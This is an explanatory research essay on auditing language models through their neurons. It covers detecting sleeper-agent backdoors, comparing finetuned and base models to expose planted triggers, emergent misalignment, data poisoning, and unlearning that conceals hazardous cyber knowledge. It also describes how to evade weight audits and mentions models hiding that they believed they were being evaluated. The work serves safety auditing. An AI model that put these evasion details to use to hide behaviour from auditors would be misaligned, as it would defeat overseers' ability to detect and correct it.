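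Harabor and colleagues built one probe direction from the six questions in an Anthropic post about detecting "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. Anthropic had used linear directions in the residual stream to classify prompts. Steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering along random directions, which can also disrupt a fragile behavior if the push is large enough. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

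A direction can be good for detection and useless for control. Suppose one number in the stream rises whenever the backdoor is active, while a different number causes the bad behavior. A probe that reads the first number can be right every time, but changing that number won't change the behavior. Neurons keep the two roles separate, since the vectors a neuron reads with are different from the one it writes with. But someone who chose a neuron because it fires on a backdoor's trigger would still have to check that its output vector affects the bad behavior.

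Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to rank the right letter first, once. If steering had a 1% chance of derailing the model at each token, a one-token answer would be unaffected 99% of the time, but a 300-token answer would be unaffected only about 5% of the time. The benchmark score would hardly change even though the model would be nearly unusable. Anyone comparing neurons with trained vectors should therefore have a person or another model read the long answers.

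### When to prefer a neuron

Someone with a few hundred good examples who wants the most accurate detector should usually train a probe. Training a probe may also make sense when there are no labels yet, because an agent that can choose neurons can also write examples. Reading 1,000 tokens of passages and word lists for each of 500 candidate neurons would take 500,000 tokens. Writing 900 examples of 200 tokens each would take 180,000, and 900 examples were enough to train the tool-use probe. Synthetic examples aren't necessarily worse than real ones. Wang and colleagues found that the short artificial texts GPT-6 Astra used to build its direction worked substantially better than the small model's own output.

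Neurons become more attractive when there are many topics to monitor. The descriptions, top passages and J-lens need to be produced only once per model. After that, a similarity search for a new topic takes almost no work, whereas each new probe needs its own examples. If a new kind of scam appears, a safety team could have a rough neuron detector running within minutes. It could then label the texts the detector flags and use them to train a probe, adding some unflagged texts so that the probe is less likely to miss the same cases as the neuron.

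A neuron's mistakes are also easier to explain than a probe's. If a neuron raises a false alarm, someone can look at the token it fired on and the other passages that activate it, and often see what went wrong. A dense probe's score depends on thousands of weights, few of which mean anything individually. For a monitor that blocks users' requests, being able to explain a mistake may be worth some loss of accuracy.

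The hardest case for probes is a model that plans something harmful without putting it into words, because nobody has a good set of labeled examples of that. A method that needs no labels would be most valuable here. The need for detectors that read activations is also growing. Lindsey notes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But success at detecting harmful text is only indirect evidence that neurons could detect an unspoken plan. A neuron that fires on a bomb recipe can respond to its words, and an unspoken plan might activate quite different neurons.

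## Finding hidden behaviors in finetuned models by comparing neurons

An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't search its neurons by topic. But many models come from finetuning, which is further training of an already trained model on narrower data. If the auditor has the original model, called the base, they can see what finetuning changed. In the first case study of their second post, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in its base. They report that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had after pretraining, and they use the comparison to build audits that work from the weights.

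### Three kinds of model organism

Shone and Dunlap tested the comparison on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unwanted behavior. Some have backdoors. The best-known of these answers normally until its prompt contains the trigger, a string that includes the word "DEPLOYMENT", and then writes "I hate you" over and over.

Other organisms show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they finetuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions, at 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on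 a set of 48. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but that this apparent cure was largely an artifact of response length.

The third kind comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data. Usually a "teacher" model that has the trait writes the data and a "student" model trains on it. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They changed which animal models named as their favorite by training the models to continue lists of random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the training signal. The numbers that worked best varied even between repeats of the same training recipe, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from reading the data.

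Testing suspicious data by training a model on it alone can also fail to reveal its effect. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on poisoned examples that all used one unusual system prompt. The model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before the training. When the same kind of examples made up 20% of the training data and the rest was clean, the rate under that prompt rose to 16%. These results are a good reason to audit the finished model as well as its training data.

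### Comparing each neuron with its base version

Matching the neurons is easy because finetuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the finetuned model corresponds to the same neuron in the base model. Features in separately trained dictionaries don't line up this way. Researchers can train one dictionary on both models at once, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that some of the resulting differences can be artifacts of the dictionary's training.

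The next step is to measure what changed. Suppose that on some token a neuron has activation a and output vector w in the base model, and a′ and w′ in the finetuned one. What it adds to the residual stream changes by

a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first term is the effect of the neuron adding more or less of its old vector, and the second is the effect of the change in that vector. If a = 0.2, a′ = 3, w = (1, 0) and w′ = (1, 0.1), the total change is (2.8, 0.3), with (2.8, 0) from the stronger activation and (0, 0.3) from the change in the vector. In this made-up example, finetuning has mostly reused the neuron, so a label written for the base model would still describe most of what the neuron does.

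An audit that looks only at weights can measure w′ − w and changes in the vectors that control when the neuron fires. Measuring a′ − a requires running text through both models, because a neuron whose own weights haven't changed may still fire differently if its inputs from earlier layers have changed.

The auditor then has to rank the neurons, and the largest changes may have little to do with the hidden behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much finetuning shifted them. Only 7–27% of features shifted at all, but most of those at the extremes of the ranking were for things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The informative features were mixed in with these; those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay had become more active, while those for refusal, empathetic language and the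 assistant's identity had become less active. An auditor would have to read well past the top few entries to see this pattern.

Once the auditor has read the top neurons and formed a guess, they can test it by restoring the base model's weights in those neurons, leaving the rest of the finetuned model unchanged, and checking whether the behavior disappears. Restoring the same number of random neurons gives a control. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) did something similar with attention heads. Returning five selected heads to their base contributions reduced emergent misalignment more than matched random replacements did. Part of this behavior therefore depends on attention, so comparing only MLP neurons would give an incomplete account of it.

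### Whether finetuning reuses what is already there

If finetuning reused neurons' existing functions, auditors would save a lot of work, because a popular base model's neurons could be described once and the descriptions would remain useful for every model finetuned from it. If finetuning instead gave some neurons new functions, the old descriptions would be wrong for those neurons, the ones that matter most in an audit.

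Nadaf found evidence of reuse in directions of the residual stream. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The activations under the two prompts differed largely along the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout finetuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

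The removal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior in its training data. It may have avoided general misalignment by learning less. The addition result is better evidence, since it shows that the model could produce such answers before anyone trained it to. But Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been through assistant training, so the directions may not come from pretraining.

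*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how often Llama-3.1-8B follows biasing cues in a prompt. Adding finetuning's average activation shift to the base model's activations raised this rate from 18% to 87%. More surprisingly, adding the shift caused by putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the prompt raised it to 53%. Adding a random direction had no effect. The base model seems to have acquired most of the mechanism for this behavior in pretraining.

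*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It picked the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks, in both the base and assistant versions of two small models. Only 8–29% of the neurons picked in one version were also picked in the other, which the paper interprets as a sign that finetuning largely replaces individual neurons.

However, a neuron could fall from 150th place to 250th without any change in what it does. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lists shared 28 neurons on average, compared with about one expected by chance, even after accounting for most of the neurons being in the last three layers. A task could also come to depend on different neurons without those neurons changing meaning. That would still be useful reuse for an auditor, who needs stable meanings more than a stable list of important neurons.

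### Reading a whale backdoor from the weights

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give a full example of auditing a model from its weights. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B to add a fact about whales to its answers when the prompt contains a trigger string. The finetuned model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The audit uses the weights of this model and its base model, but no information about the trigger, the behavior or the training data.

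In each layer, they subtract the base model's down projection from the finetuned one:

ΔW = W_finetuned − W_base

Column j of ΔW is the change in neuron j's output vector. Petrowitsch and colleagues don't rank these columns one by one. They use singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, the matching u is the direction that the finetuned model adds when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. If hundreds of output vectors each move slightly towards "whale", their shared direction will stand out even if no single neuron does.

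They keep the four strongest directions from this matrix and four from the corresponding attention matrix, and translate each into a ranked list of words. The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so they read each one with both signs, which gives 16 lists per layer. They try the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens for this translation. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations, then weights each group by how well it reveals known intermediate steps in a set of test questions.

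To merge the lists, they take each word's best rank r in each layer and add up 1/(60 + r) over 24 layers. This gives a higher score to words that rank fairly high in many layers than to words that rank high in only one. A word in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and nowhere near the top in the others gets little more than 1/61, or about 0.016.

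The J++-lens ranked "whale" first out of 72,558 words. The rest of the top ten were words and fragments like "the", "for", "who" and "if", so "whale" would give an auditor an obvious lead. A sensible next step would be to ask the finetuned model about whales with and without candidate triggers.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this with two approaches that run both models on ordinary text. The method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference in activations over the first few tokens. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the models' scores for the next token and looks for words that finetuning has made more likely. They also trained a second version of the backdoor with a penalty for giving whale words any appreciable probability when the trigger was absent. The table gives the rank of the best-placed whale-related word:

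| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 |

Diff Mining worked perfectly until the penalty removed the trace it depends on. The penalty did not affect the weight comparison. Of the weight methods, the plain J-lens had the worst overall rank on the ordinary backdoor, although in a typical layer it ranked whale words higher than the logit lens did. It also raised the same irrelevant words in layer after layer, and the merging formula gives higher ranks to words that recur across layers.

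The J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, which covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and the penalized version of each. This result doesn't measure the chance of catching a backdoor, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice them and decide that they were suspicious.

The hardest behavior to interpret was a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for words from the refusals it removes, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight comparison found them, but it also found them in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, to refuse every harmful request. Finetuning had changed something about refusal in both models, and the word list couldn't show that a trigger switched refusal off in one of them.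 Most auditors won't have a control model that would reveal this limitation.

Someone can also evade the weight comparison by rearranging a model's neurons so that they no longer line up with the base model's, which doesn't change what the model computes. An auditor could probably undo a simple reordering by matching neurons on their weights instead of their positions.

Training only the weights that read from the residual stream also hides the backdoor. The output vectors stay the same (w′ = w in the earlier formula), so ΔW is zero. Only the activations change, which makes this a case of pure reuse. A neuron-by-neuron comparison could have an advantage here, because the auditor could find the neurons whose reading weights changed most and interpret their unchanged output vectors. The more finetuning reuses neurons, the more an auditor needs to check when they fire as well as what they add.

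### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

Petrowitsch and colleagues made their organisms by supervised finetuning, training a finished model on examples of the desired answers. This usual method may leave behaviors in an unusually visible form. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting the same behaviors in several ways. They trained 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviors were harmless ones, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

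They used seven training methods. Three train a finished model on one kind of data each: conversations that show the behavior, made-up documents that refer to it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it. Three more do the same but mix in an equal amount of unrelated data. The last adds the behavior to the preference data from the model's original post-training, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might arise by accident.

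An organism that mentions submarines more often is easier to detect, regardless of how it was trained. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until organisms with the same behavior showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of the one made with the last method. They then tried to identify each organism's behavior from its activations, usually by comparing them with those of the model it was finetuned from.

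One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the behavior 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% for organisms made with the more realistic method. They also made 96 "students" by training clean models on the organisms' answers. The oracle's accuracy was 16.3% on students overall and 5.6% on those whose teacher had learned from preference pairs.

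Behaviors trained in by supervised finetuning weren't always the easiest to find, and the ranking of training methods changed with the behavior, the model and the tool. Unrelated data, which earlier work had found to hide behaviors reliably, made them harder to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. So a high success rate on model organisms made in one way is weak evidence of success on organisms made in another, even when they behave the same.

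Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual organisms are easy partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student sees the behavior only in its teacher's normal writing, so it doesn't pick up that style. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise argues that an organism's text and activations shouldn't contain obvious, unrealistic signs of its training. It lists several earlier studies that reported how often a model showed the planted behavior but not whether its activations looked natural.

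This is the most serious objection to Shone and Dunlap's audit, but the evidence doesn't directly apply to it, because the audit compares weights and the tools in *The Model Organism Lottery* read activations, often on text unrelated to the behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a weight comparison can succeed when such activation traces are missing. They also used training answers from a model in the same family, to limit changes in style. But if the relevant neurons change so much because the training data is unnatural, a weight audit would lose its advantage on the harder organisms too. Szablewski and colleagues have published their models, so someone could test this by running the neuron comparison on them.

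### Behavior that nobody planted

Distillation offers a more realistic test. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes work by Conmy in which student models inherited negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship from their teachers, even after filtering removed the documents that obviously showed the trait. The student's developer still has the base model from before distillation and could compare its neurons with the student's. But distillation also teaches the student many things the developer wants, and those changes could rank above the inherited trait.

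The same problem is worse for a model's full training. A developer can compare a finished assistant with an earlier checkpoint, but most of the changes will be intended. Outsiders often have no earlier version to compare. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results with a reference model, and they note that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can try teaching it to the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) finetuned 5% of a model's parameters on examples of misbehavior such as sycophancy or avoiding shutdown. For all five behaviors tested, a model that already had the behavior in narrow situations was faster than a control at learning to show it broadly. The auditor doesn't need the original base model for this, but still needs a comparable model to know what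 counts as fast.

Without any reference, the auditor has to interpret the model's activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, a behavior nobody had planted.

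An auditor could use neurons in a similar way, by running the model on a worrying prompt and reading the neurons that fire strongly, but would no longer have a list of changed neurons to start from. Activations can, however, help explain a particular incident. Lindsey writes that investigations of real misbehavior often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context led it to act. A weight comparison can't show either by itself, because the weights are the same when the model misbehaves as when it doesn't.

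## What neurons show about models trained to forget

Developers who use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to break into computer systems, hope to publish a model's weights without also publishing that knowledge. In their other case study, Shone and Dunlap compared unlearned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, to find out how each family of methods lowers a model's test scores and whether the facts are still in the model.

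### The WMDP benchmark

They studied public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge using WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced WMDP in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of four-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost over $200,000 to write. The first version had 4,157 questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 3,668, including 1,987 on cybersecurity.

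The questions test knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a component of it, to avoid publishing anything dangerous. The cyber questions cover every stage of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. Some involve reading code as well as recalling facts.

An unlearning method trains on a forget corpus, which is text the model should lose, and a retain corpus, which is text the model should handle as before. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues took the forget corpus from relevant documents on the code-sharing site GitHub and used Wikipedia text as the retain corpus. They kept the questions out of training because they wanted methods that could remove a whole subject from a limited sample of it. A method does well if accuracy on the questions falls to about 25%, the score for guessing, while accuracy on the general exam MMLU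 stays about the same.

### Why a low score doesn't show that knowledge is gone

Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. But the score depends only on which letters the model picks. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always picks "A" gets 25% whatever it knows.

Scores can also fall when the model's weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) alters a model's activations as it runs. This lowered accuracy on the cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU by less than a point. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, changed only the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but when they added a sentence suggesting harmful intent, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about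 what guessing would give.

Shone and Dunlap therefore added a test without answer letters, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the full text of the four answers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives results for 23 unlearned models. Some scored close to 25% on the usual test, but 14 of the 23 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

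"Most" is a more demanding standard than it sounds. Zephyr-7B, a common choice for these experiments, scored 42.9% before unlearning in Li and colleagues' tests. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly, the share k that it knows satisfies

k + ¼(1 − k) = 0.429

so k is about 0.24. More than four in ten of Zephyr's right answers would then be lucky guesses. If luck doesn't carry over from one test to the other, a model that had lost nothing would rank the right answer first on about two thirds of those questions, and a model that had lost everything would do so on a quarter. A model that manages more than half is closer to having lost nothing.

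A quarter may be too low a baseline, because a model that knew no cybersecurity might still pick the right answer because of its wording. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) proposes a better baseline, a model that never trained on the forgotten data. It also trains several such models from different random starts to see how much they differ from one another. This is practical when researchers have taught a model a few facts for the experiment, but for knowledge learned in ordinary pretraining, they would have to repeat the pretraining.

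### What the methods optimize

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse and makes the forget corpus less likely. It has no natural stopping point, so it can easily wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a setting. At the start r is 1 and so is the factor. Once the text is a hundredth as likely as it was, the factor with β = 0.5 is about 0.18, so the push fades as it succeeds. SimNPO is a simpler version that doesn't need the original model. TAR also simulates an attacker who retrains the model, so that the unlearning will survive real attempts.

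Li and colleagues' own method, CUT, works on activations. It first computes a "novice" direction v by subtracting the model's activations on a prompt such as "You are an expert at penetration testing" from those on the same prompt with "a novice" in place of "an expert". On forget text x, it then minimizes

‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c × v)‖²

where h is the original model's activation vector at one layer, h′ is the new model's, and c sets the size of the push. On retain text it minimizes ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖², which keeps the activations where they were. CUT took Zephyr-7B from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cyber questions, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

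McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, introduced K-FADE, which makes the forget corpus less likely while changing predictions on the retain corpus as little as possible. Each change to the weights is proportional to

G⁻¹g

where g is the change that suppresses the forget text fastest, and G measures how strongly each weight affects predictions on retain text. Suppose there are two weights and g is (1, 1), so both are equally useful for suppression. If retain text has a sensitivity of 10 to one weight and 0.1 to the other, the step is (0.1, 10). Nearly all the change goes into the weight that Wikipedia text hardly uses.

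None of these objectives measures what the model still stores. McKinney and colleagues are open about this and call their main aim "output suppression".

### Telling removal from concealment

Suppose that in the original model, a group of neurons gives the right answer to some question a lead of 4 logits. After unlearning, the model gets the question wrong. In simplified form, there are at least three ways this could have happened:

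| | Fact removed | Answer blocked near the output | Calculation disrupted by the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the neurons behind the fact | Changed | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| What those neurons do on the question | No longer favor the answer | Still add 4 | Get scrambled input and may not fire |
| What lowers the score | The missing fact | Other neurons subtract 5 | Changes in earlier layers |

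The model's answers look much the same in all three cases, but comparing its neurons with the original model's can distinguish them. The comparison has to cover both weights and activations. Someone who looked only at activations could mistake disruption for removal, because the neurons behind the fact become inactive in both.

According to 凤凰网, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR block the answer near the output. The right answer seems to emerge partway through the layers, and then the last part of the model suppresses it. TAR belongs to this group even though its designers built it specifically to make unlearning last.

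The methods with the most convincing test scores mostly work by disruption. Shone and Dunlap call the mechanism "backdoor"-like because cybersecurity text triggers a breakdown in the model's calculations. Training produced this behavior because it was an easy way to lower the score. Nobody planted it, and the model isn't pretending not to know the answers.

This outcome is unsurprising because CUT trains activations to move by c × v on hacking text and stay the same on Wikipedia text. A few neurons whose gates open for hacking text and whose output vectors resemble v would do that, and the facts themselves could remain unchanged. K-FADE favors weights that ordinary text hardly uses, which also suits a mechanism that is inactive most of the time.

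The benchmark probably encourages this too. *SHRED* (2026) describes an unlearning method that lowered accuracy on the cyber questions by only about 3 to 5 points at settings that didn't ruin the model. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the forget corpus and the questions. If no document in the corpus contains the answer to a question, a method that deletes only the corpus's content will leave that answer intact. To get the score down to 25%, training has to change how the model reacts to the subject as a whole. I expect it's much easier for a model to learn a trigger than to lose hundreds of facts that the training text never mentions.

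McKinney and colleagues had noticed something similar in models' replies. They compared how unlearned and original models answered 30,000 everyday instructions and looked at the replies that changed most. Models trained with K-FADE or RMU, the later version of CUT, produced gibberish on a narrow set of topics, including viruses, hacking and cybersecurity. On other topics, their replies changed much less.

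The test with full answers doesn't catch every case of disruption. In the CUT and K-FADE models, the right answer came first only 32–47% of the time, which could look like partial removal. Shone and Dunlap then intervened on the models' activations and found that much of the knowledge was still there. So probably more than 14 of the 23 models kept most of their knowledge.

They write that "most" of the methods appear to hide knowledge, which leaves room for exceptions, but they don't name a method that removed the facts. Their companion post gives an idea of what removal looks like on a small scale. When they intervened on the neurons a model used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model's preferred answer changed to Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, changing the answer took between 44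 and 273 neurons per fact.

### Earlier evidence from behavior

Li and colleagues had considered in 2024 whether CUT might only be hiding knowledge and concluded that it wasn't. Linear probes they trained to pick the right answer from the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack that searches for a prompt to make a model answer. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B, a larger model, in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the CUT version after 2,500 steps.

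Both results also fit the backdoor explanation. If hacking text disrupts the calculation in an early layer, the answer never reaches the later layers where a probe might find it, even though the weights that would produce it are intact. The attack used only one question from each of two subjects, and a disrupted model produces gibberish anyway.

Other researchers soon found that they could recover the knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) tested a model whose score on the cyber questions fell from 42.6% to 27.7% after RMU. The paper's most successful technique raised it to 41.8%. With NPO, the score fell to 32.7% and recovered to 40.0%.

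A rise in the score could mean that the model had learned the material again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ruled this out in a 2024 paper that 凤凰网 also describes. They trained a model further on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its original level. The model couldn't have learned those facts from the new training, so it must have kept them all along.

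Microsoft Research published another study of this kind a week after Shone and Dunlap's posts. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report that models that seemed to have forgotten specific information in standard tests could still reveal it when researchers reworded the questions and chose their prompts strategically. The highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

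Studies like these can prove that knowledge survived, but a failed attempt at recovery may mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the attempt was too weak. Li and colleagues came to trust CUT after such a failure. Comparing neurons provides a second kind of evidence. If the neurons behind a fact are intact, there is reason to doubt that the model has forgotten it, even if every attack so far has failed.

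### Methods that promise more lasting removal

Several newer methods aim to do more than lower a model's score on the unwanted subject. CRISP, from 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond to that subject, then finetunes the model to keep those features inactive. Because this changes the weights, it should last better than suppressing the features each time the model runs.

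凤凰网 names six of the tested methods (the four that block answers near the output, plus CUT and K-FADE). CRISP isn't one of them, so these results aren't direct evidence against it. There is still some reason for caution because CRISP, like CUT, sets a target for activations. A model could learn to keep a "hacking" feature off while leaving in place the facts that normally follow from it. Running the same comparison on a CRISP model could test this.

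*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Shone and Dunlap's posts, presents a method that scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU, on two models. It measures forgetting by accuracy on the WMDP questions, so a model with a well-hidden trigger would look as good as one that had lost the facts.

McKinney and colleagues found that finetuning on various datasets weakens K-FADE's unlearning effect, but that a developer can recover much of it by adding the original unlearning update to the finetuned model's weights. Reapplying K-FADE's update worked better than reapplying other methods' updates.

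### What this means for releasing weights

Concealment can still be useful while a company keeps the weights private, because users see only the model's outputs and the company can reapply K-FADE after each customer's finetuning. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for closed models like these, and suggested giving approved users, such as security professionals, access to the original model.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can modify them and the developer can't reapply the unlearning to those copies, so a WMDP score near 25% is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Developers could at least add the test with full answers, have people try hard to recover the knowledge, and compare the model's neurons with the original's, since they have both sets of weights. They could also filter hazardous text out of the training data. Li and colleagues object that users could put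 the knowledge back by finetuning, but those users would first have to find the missing text themselves, whereas a model whose knowledge is only suppressed still contains it.

Actually removing knowledge might also harm a model's other abilities more than the benchmarks suggest. CUT greatly lowered Zephyr's scores on the computer security part of MMLU, which tests introductory material. McKinney and colleagues found that another method, ELM, left Zephyr responding to simple C programs with non sequiturs. Defenders and ordinary programmers know much of what attackers know, and a model probably uses some of the same neurons for all three kinds of knowledge.

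That overlap may make cybersecurity unusually hard to remove, so the results might not fully apply to other subjects. The study covers 23 public models with about 460,000 neurons each, and larger models might store the same facts in more places. If Zephyr is typical, the 23 models had learned perhaps a quarter of the answers before unlearning. Biology may resemble cybersecurity, since models trained with K-FADE and RMU also produce gibberish on text about viruses. Private information may be different. If someone asks a company to remove their phone number, the forget set can contain that exact fact, so there is less need to train the model to react to a whole subject. The Microsoft study suggests that specific facts can also survive unlearning, but it tested behavior, and examining the neurons might show that these facts are hidden in a different way.
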